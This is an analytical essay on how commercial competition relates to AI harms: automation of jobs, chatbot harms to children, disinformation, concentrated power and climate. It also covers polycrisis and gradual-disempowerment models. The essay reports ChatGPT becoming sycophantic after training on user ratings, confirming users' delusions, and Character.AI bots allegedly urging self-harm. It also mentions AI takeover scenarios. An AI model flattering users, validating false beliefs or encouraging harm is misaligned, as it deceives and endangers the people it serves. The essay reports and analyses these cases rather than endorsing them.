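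Acemoglu doubts that the number of companies matters most. Breaking up the largest ones would not be enough, because a larger group of companies might all have the same business model. Ten companies that made their money from advertising, for example, could all try to keep their users hooked.

Suppose a government split the largest AI companies into ten smaller ones. The racing account predicts more hurried releases, the monopoly account predicts better treatment of customers, and Acemoglu's account predicts that companies would automate jobs and collect data much as before. All three predictions could come true, since they concern different things. The accounts contradict one another only if each is meant to explain all of the harms.

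The effect of competition on safety may depend on who bears the cost of mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses, such as travel agencies, that all use one supplier's language model to serve their customers. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agencies bear the cost through lost reputation or fines. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from the others, so competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little, because it does not receive the full benefit of a safer model. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, and that researchers need to establish its effects in each setting.

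There may also be a limit to how many leading AI companies can survive. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. They want competition authorities to ensure that newcomers can still challenge the leader. The leading companies still compete with each other in 2026, which suggests that any such tendency has not yet produced a monopoly.

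The disagreement became practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that critics warned government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Both sides could be right, because a rule that slowed everyone might reduce the danger while preserving the leaders' advantage. The paper's model suggests that competition doesn't always lead to a race. In the model, two companies with equally capable AI both pause while the danger is small, and race only once their capabilities are far enough ahead of what is safe.

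Later that month, six large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not restrict how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from moving faster. In the same model, laboratories slow down if they all publish their findings about AI's capabilities immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so none gains from being first, even though the competitors remain. Real companies publish late and keep some research secret, and whatever they publish also reaches rivals abroad.

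## Testing the commercial explanation on each harm

To test the commercial explanation, we need to know for each harm what a company gains by causing or tolerating it, whether companies have acted for that reason, and how much harm would remain if the gain disappeared. Companies seldom write down their motives, so the second question is the hardest to answer. The best evidence on motives concerns chatbots, because lawsuits and employees have made internal discussions public.

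### Jobs

We can test Acemoglu's argument about excessive automation with another example. Suppose a company pays a worker 50 dollars an hour, a machine can do the same work for 45, and the worker's next-best job is worth 30. If the company buys the machine, it gains 5 dollars an hour and the worker loses 20. Society loses a net 15 dollars an hour because it spends 45 on a machine to free an hour of work worth 30.

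The example assumes that the machine produces exactly as much as the worker and that the worker moves to the other job at once. It also assumes that the 50 dollars includes a premium, perhaps because a union won it or the employer pays extra to keep staff from leaving.

Machines often do more than the people they replace. If this one produces an extra 20 dollars' worth an hour, the company gains 25, the worker still loses 20, and society gains 5. A cheaper machine can also turn society's loss into a gain. Society loses only while the machine costs between 30 and 50 dollars, and its cost would fall through that range in less than three months at the 13-fold annual fall in AI costs that Epoch AI estimated. Real companies would take longer, because they also pay to fit the machine into their work and to have people check it. Higher productivity can prevent the waste, but the worker loses 20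 dollars an hour in every case.

Acemoglu worries most about machines that remain wasteful. Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) describes his fear of "so-so automation", such as self-checkout kiosks and telephone menus, which lets companies cut jobs without becoming much more productive.

There is evidence that companies have automated in this way before. *Study* (Dizikes, 2026) describes research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, on 500 demographic groups and 49 American industries from 1980 to 2016. They found that companies often used automation to replace workers who earned a wage premium, meaning more than comparable people elsewhere. They estimate that targeting these workers offset 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation. They also attribute 52 per cent of the growth in income inequality to automation,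 including about 10 percentage points from replacing workers with a wage premium.

These data end before language models existed. Within the groups that automation affected then, the largest effects were on workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, whereas the recent fall in hiring is among beginners. Beginners can also lose a wage premium, if a first job in software pays more than the restaurant job they take instead. The fall in earnings among graduates in exposed subjects fits this account, but it doesn't show that the AI their employers use costs more than the graduates' time is worth.

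The wage premium would give even a company without competitors a reason to replace workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a different mechanism that requires competition. Dismissed workers have less to spend, so their former employers lose some sales. Suppose the worker who now earns 20 dollars an hour less would have spent half of that money on the industry's own products. The industry loses 10 dollars in sales and saves 5 in costs. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would keep the worker. One of ten equal competitors would bear only a tenth of the loss, or 1 dollar, so it would gain 4 dollars by buying the machine. If all ten do the same, each saves 5 dollars in costs but loses 10 in sales.

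Suppose automating a task saves a company *s* but costs the industry *ℓ* in sales. If *N* equal companies share that loss, each gains by automating whenever *s* exceeds *ℓ/N*, although together they gain only when *s* exceeds *ℓ*. More competitors therefore mean more excessive automation, even when every company foresees the lost sales.

How much this matters depends on how much workers spend in their own industry. Bank clerks, for example, spend little of their pay on banking. If the worker would have spent only a twentieth of the lost 20 dollars in the industry, automating would lose the industry 1 dollar and save it 5, so even a monopolist would automate. Other industries would lose the rest of the spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the economy may not make up for such losses quickly, but their paper is theoretical and does not measure the losses.

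Some of the job losses would happen even without commercial pressure, because public hospitals and charities also want to cut costs. The evidence therefore only partly supports the commercial explanation for jobs. The commercial incentive is real and seems to have caused waste before 2016, but nobody has measured how much of AI's effect on hiring is excessive in Acemoglu's sense.

### Children's mental health

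The best-documented case of commercial pressure concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the chatbot also reinforced negative emotions and urged impulsive actions.

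The fault arose in training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and the company thinks the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

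OpenAI had a chance to notice the sycophancy before the release, because some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' response, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the trial were also more likely to come back to the chatbot every day, which had by then become an important measure of success. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the update, but OpenAI gave more weight to the figures and released it. OpenAI then returned to a version from March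 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic, to keep that version's gains in science and coding.

Part of the cause was technical, since a charity that trained its chatbot on users' ratings would probably make it sycophantic too. OpenAI's published guidelines instructed its models not to be sycophantic, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Commercial motives better explain the decision to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw the update quickly, because its most vocal users hated it.

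The withdrawn update can't explain Adam Raine's death, which came two weeks earlier, and three days of flattery is weak evidence about children's mental health in general. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a more relevant study, which followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. If heavy use causes some of that, a company that tries to increase use will do harm. But the distress may have come before the heavy use.

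That August OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and which outside experts judged safer. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. This is good evidence that safety and growth conflicted, but not that OpenAI made the chatbot more dangerous to reach the goal.

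OpenAI was more cautious when it had less to lose. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, its staff debated whether to let the companion service Replika use its technology, because some Replika users depended emotionally on their chatbots. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By late 2025 it planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Competition had grown by then, but so had the company's safeguards, and Altman said it had mitigated the serious mental health problems.

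Internal documents from Meta point to a similar conflict. New Mexico's attorney general filed them in a lawsuit, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them. The state alleges that Meta, driven by its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's advice about companion chatbots. In a March 2024 message, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

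According to the fuller text in Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), the filing contains nothing Zuckerberg wrote. Another message relays his view that at least younger teenagers should not have sexually explicit conversations with the chatbots. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking. A summary of one meeting gives his reasons as choice and "non-censorship", not revenue or rivals. Even if the state is right that he overruled his staff, the motive is less clear than in OpenAI's case.

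Other claims remain allegations. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing OpenAI accuse it of using flattery and imitating human emotion to keep people chatting, and of rushing releases with too little safety testing. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, describes an allegation in a filing that Character.AI's chatbots sometimes advised users to kill themselves. No company gains from such advice, so if the allegation is true, the immediate cause was probably a technical failure. Commercial pressure might still explain why the company released chatbots that could fail in this way.

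Companies under similar pressure have also behaved differently, so managers evidently have some freedom. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI released its update without one. Character.AI eventually restricted some features for minors voluntarily, but the states warned that these limits were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

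Of these harms, the commercial explanation has the strongest support for children's mental health, because there are records of people inside a company weighing growth against a warning. But without commercial pressure, lonely teenagers would still become attached to friendly chatbots, and training on ratings would still encourage flattery. The evidence is also about how companies designed and released chatbots, and doesn't show how many children those decisions harmed.

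### A race between two companies

A simple game shows how competition could lead even a careful company to release a product too early. Companies A and B each decide whether to test a chatbot thoroughly or rush it out. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A earns 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A earns 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. A therefore earns more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both rush and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both tested. These profits leave out any harm to users, so the result for society may be worse.

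If the law makes any company that rushes pay 2, rushing brings A 2 if B tests and 0 if B rushes, while testing still brings 3 or 1. Both companies now test, so neither pays. Any payment above 1 would be enough, because a company gains only 1 by rushing. But the effect depends on how likely a company thinks it is to pay. If it sees a 40 per cent chance of paying the 2, its expected cost is 0.8, and it will still rush.

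Customers can also change what the companies earn. If they notice careless releases, and a company that rushes alone therefore earns 2.5 instead of 4, A does best to test when B tests and to rush when B rushes. The two companies could then be careful without any law if they trusted each other, but otherwise they would race.

Meta's August 2026 settlement with American states and territories over social media contains provisions that fit the original game well. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to limit how long and how late teenagers could use its apps. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of the $17.1 billion, along with stricter limits, depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent duties. The condition can lapse if a new app attracts at least 5 million teenagers who spend half an hour a day on it for four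 months. Meta evidently expected to lose teenagers' time to rivals if it alone restricted their use.

In *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, Rossini (2026) sees the deal less flatteringly, as partly an attempt to constrain TikTok and YouTube. By November, Google, Meta and TikTok had sued to block a California law meant to protect minors from social media addiction, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026). If Meta had only wanted its rivals to face the same limits, it might have welcomed a law that bound all of them, unless the law went too far in other ways.

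It is also unclear whether the payments are large enough to change behaviour. Meta's revenue in 2025 was 201 billion dollars (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), so 17 billion spread over ten years is less than 1 per cent of revenue a year. In the New Mexico case, a judge ordered Meta to pay 567 million dollars, about one day's revenue (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But deterrence depends on how these sums compare with the extra profit from the harmful features, which outsiders do not know.

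In the two-company game, a company that promises to test only gives its rival a chance to rush. UChicago Harris (2026) summarises a working paper with a richer model of the race to human-level AI. In that model, more competitors lead each company to shift resources from safety to speed, but if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, the others slow down too. The economists add that companies may sincerely want common rules, because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Executives who call for regulation may therefore have a motive other than public spirit or a wish to shut out newcomers.

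### Disinformation

A website funded by advertising earns money whenever somebody looks at a page, whether or not the page is true. Suppose an article costs $50 to write and earns $2 from advertisements, so nobody would publish it for profit. If AI writes it for 5 cents, the publisher makes $1.95 per article, or $1,950 a day by publishing a thousand a day. Without the advertising income, there would be no reason to publish, so the commercial explanation works well for this kind of content, as long as the site can find readers.

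State propaganda doesn't need to make money. The Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to fabricate news articles wanted influence, which a government will fund from its budget. Commercial pressure may even have worked against them, since OpenAI, which stopped them, had a reputation to protect. Political campaigns pay for misleading advertisements to win votes, and would still want to even if every AI developer were a nonprofit, although the platforms that carry the advertisements profit from them.

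Commercial pressure may also spread falsehoods that nobody planned. The New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The same tendency to please users that made the chatbot flattering could lead it to confirm their political delusions. But the main chatbots mostly corrected false claims about elections when researchers tested them in 2026.

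The evidence therefore partly supports the commercial explanation for content that earns advertising money and for chatbots that tell people what they want to hear, but supports it only weakly for state propaganda.

### Concentrated power

AI companies gain from market power, and some spend money on elections to influence the laws they will have to obey. But the cost of AI would favour large organisations even if nobody sought a profit. If training a model costs 1 billion dollars, that is 1,000 dollars per user with 1 million users, but only 10 dollars with 100 million. This is an economy of scale, where the average cost falls as the number of customers grows. A public agency's average cost would fall in the same way, and a country that replaced its AI companies with one state laboratory would end the commercial race between them but concentrate control even further.

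Rivalry between states is another separate cause. A government that fears a neighbour's army may rush to build military AI without selling anything. The two-company game also describes this rivalry, except that no court can reliably hold both states liable for rushing. Commercial pressure may give a government better models, but it does not explain why a president would want soldiers or machines that obey him rather than the law.

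Public authorities have also seriously harmed people with little power by using automated systems. The Dutch tax authority looked for benefit fraud with an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines*. Officials suspended families' benefits and demanded repayments that sometimes reached six figures. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that thousands of people fell into poverty or deeper into it, that couples separated, and that some parents died by suicide.

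The authority did not stand to profit from any of this, and the scandal eventually brought down the Dutch government, as Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) notes. In Australia's similar "robodebt" scandal, an automated system for detecting benefit fraud took nearly 1 billion dollars from hundreds of thousands of innocent people, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

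Weak accountability, which can exist with or without a market, better describes what these governments share with a careless company than commercial pressure does. Both governments may have wanted to save money, but nearly every organisation wants that. If that counts as commercial pressure, the commercial explanation covers any harm, and no evidence could count against it.

The commercial explanation is well supported for market power and lobbying, although returns to scale would keep the number of leading developers small in any case. It is weakly supported for a government's misuse of AI against its citizens and for the risk of a coup. If a coup is the most serious of these dangers, commercial pressure best explains the less serious forms of concentrated power.

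### Climate

AI companies race to build data centres because computing power lets them train better models and serve more customers, and this affects how much electricity they use. Each unit of that electricity would produce the same amount of carbon dioxide if a publicly owned data centre or a steel mill on the same grid used it. In most places, companies pay less than the full cost of the climate damage from these emissions, or nothing at all. This was true of coal and gas long before AI.

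Suppose racing has raised AI's electricity use by 50 per cent, from 100 units to 150. Ending the race would then cut AI's emissions by a third. Running the same data centres entirely on clean electricity would cut the emissions from their electricity use to almost nothing, whether or not the race continued, and would also help reduce the far larger emissions from everything else that uses the grid.

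The two causes interact when a developer faces a long wait for a grid connection. Suppose it can open a one-gigawatt data centre two years early by burning gas on site, and would make a profit of 3 billion dollars in each of those years. The gas would emit about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Even at a carbon price of 200 dollars a tonne, the developer would pay 700 million dollars a year and still burn the gas. Once it had a grid connection, the charge would give it a strong reason to switch to cleaner electricity, if the grid offered it. In this example, the developer starts burning gas because it is in a hurry, but without a carbon price it might go on doing so for decades.

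Competing companies also choose different energy sources. Google buys clean electricity, while some developers plan to burn gas. The evidence partly supports the commercial explanation for the speed and size of the build-out, but only weakly supports it for the emissions from each unit of electricity.

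## How one harm can worsen another

Commercial pressure explains manipulative chatbots much better than it explains a tax authority's misuse of an algorithm. But one harm can make another worse even when their causes differ. For example, a drought and a recession may start for unrelated reasons, but a country in recession has less money to help farmers through the drought.

### Bales's polycrisis model

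A polycrisis is a group of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides the idea that AI could cause one into three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lower wages.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

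The main argument for the second claim is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Suppose a police force can investigate 100 serious computer crimes a month, and AI leads to 70 cases of fraud and 60 of sabotage. The force could handle either alone, but together they leave 30 cases uninvestigated.

Bales thinks AI's harms could exhaust whole institutions in this way, just as Covid at its peak left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Unemployment and inequality could also cause unrest that weakens the state. Rich people could protect themselves, for example with private hospitals, and lose interest in problems they have the power to solve. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problems are.

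In a society weakened like this, a few people might gain lasting control, or companies and governments might hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow goals. AI systems might also seize power themselves, and less capable systems could succeed if society were too divided to respond.

Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to investigate, just as NASA studies how a space mission could fail. The article focuses on harmful interactions, sets aside AI's benefits, and does not estimate how strong the interactions are or how likely a catastrophe is. Strictly speaking, the third claim would be true even if one harm were catastrophic by itself. The most distinctive possibility, a catastrophe that none of the harms would have caused alone, remains unproved.

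The strength of the interactions matters most when harms form a loop. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation disrupts society, which raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more susceptible to disinformation. Suppose each trip round the loop adds a fraction *r* of the damage that the previous trip added. An initial 100 units of damage then grows to

100 + 100*r* + 100*r*² + … = 100/(1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1.

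The total is 111 units if *r* is 0.1, but 1,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the damage keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Judging how dangerous a loop is therefore requires some estimate of *r* as well as evidence that the loop exists.

### When institutions need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Gradual Disempowerment* why harms in different parts of society might worsen together. People influence companies and governments by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them to function. A government that ruins its citizens loses taxes and soldiers, and even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse orders. AI could make institutions depend less on people in the economy, culture and the state at the same time.

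Workers' pay is about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending is about 70 per cent, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend unless governments redistributed money, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems that write and spread ideas could keep spreading them after those followers are gone.

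Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might likewise have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Governments also can't collect taxes or keep order unless most people comply willingly, but AI surveillance and policing could make that willingness less necessary.

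Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a government repairs a damaged economy, the repair can create a weakness elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on the state more than the state depends on them. Companies can also use their profits from replacing workers to influence laws and public opinion, just as tobacco companies influenced both for decades to protect their sales. People could lose their influence in these ways without any AI system plotting against them. If the loss were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone remained comfortable.

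The harms may also share a cause, even if they worsen one another. Kulveit and colleagues think competition pushes companies and states to replace people, because those that refuse will lose to those that don't.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers such fears by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Votes do help protect pensioners, who do little paid work but whose pensions few democratic governments dare to cut. But pensioners also have allies among workers who expect to grow old, and nobody knows whether votes would protect a population whose work was hardly needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue but matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws that few people understand.

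### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over the world. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. On this view, disinformation and job losses can contribute to existential risk even if AI never becomes superintelligent.

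Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

This thought experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the accumulated harms, because losing power on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A more informative scenario would use a shock that a healthy society would survive but a weakened one would not.

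Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is far more interconnected, citing Covid, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered, and scientists in different countries developed vaccines within a year, so close connections can also help the world recover.

### From lost jobs to weaker laws

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a chain of effects that starts with AI replacing workers. The remaining workers lose bargaining power, their unions weaken, and politicians come under less pressure to resist the AI industry's lobbying. The resulting laws let companies replace more workers. There is evidence for some of these links, though most of it concerns older technology.

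The evidence that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations is fairly good, but the evidence that it has lowered pay is weaker. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) describes a paper from the investment firm Apollo, which found that after 2023 real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with low exposure. Employment in the exposed occupations did not change, according to Fortune (2026), and one of the paper's economists concludes that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. But *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) found that wages also grew more slowly in exposed occupations between 2019 and 2023, mostly before ChatGPT, and that the gap was about three-fifths as large between 2015 and 2019. Since wages in these occupations were already falling behind, AI may explain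 only part of Apollo's result.

An employer can gain bargaining power from AI that it doesn't use. Suppose a worker produces $60 an hour for her employer and could earn $20 elsewhere. If they split the $40 difference equally, her wage is $40. Now suppose AI could do her job and leave the employer with $20 an hour after costs. The gain from working together falls to $20 (60 − 20 − 20), so with an equal split she keeps her job but her wage drops by a quarter, to $30.

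*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2023) finds the same effect in a model of the whole economy. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) finds in American survey data that the threat of automation lowered wages even where employers had not adopted the technology, and that the effect was larger where unions were stronger. There is little evidence on AI beyond examples. Quartz (2026) quotes Daniel Keum, a business professor at Columbia, as saying that a junior lawyer who could once demand 20 per cent of billable hours now accepts 10 because the firm could use AI instead.

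The evidence for the link to unions comes from two studies of industrial robots. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) covered 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots. It fell because jobs moved to industries with fewer union members; membership did not clearly decline within the industries that adopted the robots. That mechanism may matter less for AI, at least in the United States, where few software developers or call-centre workers belong to a union.

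*Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) finds that one more robot per thousand workers made members of the US Congress about two percentage points less likely to vote as unions wanted (the paper's introduction puts it at 1.3 points). Campaign contributions from workers also fell. To separate the effect of robots from that of local conditions, Balcázar predicted robot adoption in American districts from the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. The main reason for the political effects was lower union membership, not unemployment. Balcázar argues that robots make skilled workers more productive, so those workers have less to gain from joining a union. If AI works the same way, it could weaken unions even without causing job losses.

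Other evidence also suggests that weaker unions change politics. Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018), in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, studied American "right-to-work" laws, which let employees benefit from a union's agreement without paying towards its costs. After these laws passed, turnout was two percentage points lower, fewer working-class candidates won office, and state policy became more conservative. Laws, rather than machines, weakened the unions in this study. It is also unclear how far unions protect democracy. Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026) warn that people who call unions a "bulwark of democracy" tend to confuse preventing antidemocratic politicians from taking power with resisting them afterwards.

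The last part of the chain is conjecture. Nobody has shown that AI companies get more of what they want from legislators where unions have weakened, or that the resulting laws lead to more job losses. Balcázar could not test lobbying because the data were not detailed enough. Supporters of tighter rules even outspent their opponents in the 2026 midterms, although much of the supporters' money came from an AI company rather than from workers.

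Even if every link is real, the loop may be weak. Suppose it has five links, from lost jobs through bargaining power, unions, political pressure and laws back to lost jobs, and each link passes on half of the change it receives. Then *r*, the share of the original change that returns after one trip around the loop, is 1/32, and the loop adds only about 3 per cent to the original job losses.

### When anger corrects a harm

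Harm can also provoke people to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised resistance. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who mentions correcting feedback but expects it to weaken as damage accumulates. Bales also concedes that a dramatic AI accident could lead to regulation that reduces other harms.

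In the loop formula, *r* is negative when harm leads to correction. If *r* is −0.5, 100 units of damage lead to rules that prevent 50. Complacency then lets 25 return, and the total eventually settles at about 67.

Workers and voters are already acting to limit some of these harms. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a survey of European service-sector unions in which 20 per cent reported a collective agreement covering AI and 42 per cent were in talks about it. In a June 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers, reported by Fortune, half said they were actively resisting new AI tools. In the 2026 midterms, voters opposed data centres in nearly every local measure on them.

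Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Those earlier victims included the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 but had little lasting effect.

However, the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them. Their success doesn't show that a strike would work once AI could write the scripts, the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Whether people correct these harms in time depends on whether they act while they still have that leverage.

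Automation can also hide a harm, so that it takes longer to correct. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that in Australia's robodebt scandal, the automated system made it so hard for poor people to challenge debt notices that ministers did not see the damage until its scale forced a public inquiry.

### How to test for interaction

A riot over lost jobs could count as a correction, because it frightens a government into acting, or as a further harm, because it weakens the state. If a theory can explain either result after the fact, neither result tests it. Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection by arguing that complexity is an advantage because the world is complex. That may make the theory realistic, but it doesn't tell us what would prove it wrong. She accepts that researchers still need to build models of these feedbacks and check them against historical data and experiments.

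*Polycrisis Core Model v2.5* (Homer-Dixon, 2025) describes a mathematical model of crises in general that covers 11 global systems. These systems can influence one another in 110 ways, counting each direction separately, and the model relies on qualitative judgements about these influences. The mathematics can show what follows from the judgements, but not whether they are right.

A narrower claim, that two particular harms interact, is easier to test. Suppose trust in elections falls by 2 points in regions with heavy AI job losses but few fake videos, and by 3 points in regions with many fake videos but few job losses. If the effects simply add up, trust should fall by 5 points in regions with both. A fall of 9 points would suggest that the harms interact.

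Those regions may differ in other ways, so researchers would also need a change in one harm that came from outside, as Balcázar had with European robots. They could then check whether the other harm changed later, and whether the effect disappeared when the supposed link between the two harms, such as union membership, stayed the same. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how changes in one part of society affect others, including how far AI takes part in lobbying.

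Legislators' votes on AI would be the most useful evidence of how job losses affect AI laws. If legislators from districts that lose many jobs to AI become less willing to limit the technology, especially where unions have shrunk, the harms reinforce each other. If they become more willing, job losses are producing the correction that Jedlička expects.

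## Whether concern about catastrophe crowds out everyday harms

If everyday harms can add up to a catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh argues, people who fear catastrophe have a reason to work on everyday harms too. But critics think that in practice, talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI is already hurting.

They claim that such talk takes away public attention, money and researchers, and lawmakers' time. Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, voters might worry about jobs as much as ever while a foundation moves its grants to extinction research. An experiment on readers can test only the claim about public attention. Testing the claim about money and researchers requires figures on who funds what, and testing the claim about lawmakers requires a record of what legislatures did before and after the warnings.

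### The critics' case

In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender object to how AI companies used the companies' own warnings. In the summer of 2023, executives met President Biden and made what Hanna and Bender call "toothless" voluntary promises about AI's gravest risks. Meanwhile, gig workers were doing repetitive and often traumatic work, labelling data to stop chatbots from producing vile text, and employers were laying people off and rehiring them at lower pay to correct what AI had written. Hanna and Bender also think bad research adds to the fear of extinction. They say companies publish impressive claims about their models but keep the training data secret, so outsiders cannot check the claims, and people who fear extinction then cite the claims.

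Lennard finds the timing of the September 2026 warnings suspicious, because they came as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She adds that the people who profit from the AI boom are likely to profit from spending on AI safety too. Common Dreams' *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues that companies spread fear of human extinction to win favourable regulation.

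If the warnings were meant to impress investors or the public, they were not working well that month. Lennard herself notes that AI shares had fallen amid the warnings. In the Quinnipiac University Poll at the end of September, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The charge about regulation is harder to dismiss, because the companies might still shape those standards to suit themselves.

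We also can't tell whether a warning is true from the motive behind it. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The distraction claim doesn't depend on motive either, since a sincere warning could crowd out other news as easily as a cynical one.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, two with Americans and one with equal numbers of Americans and Britons. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits,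 and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

The headlines about extinction made people more afraid of it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 rise could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing.

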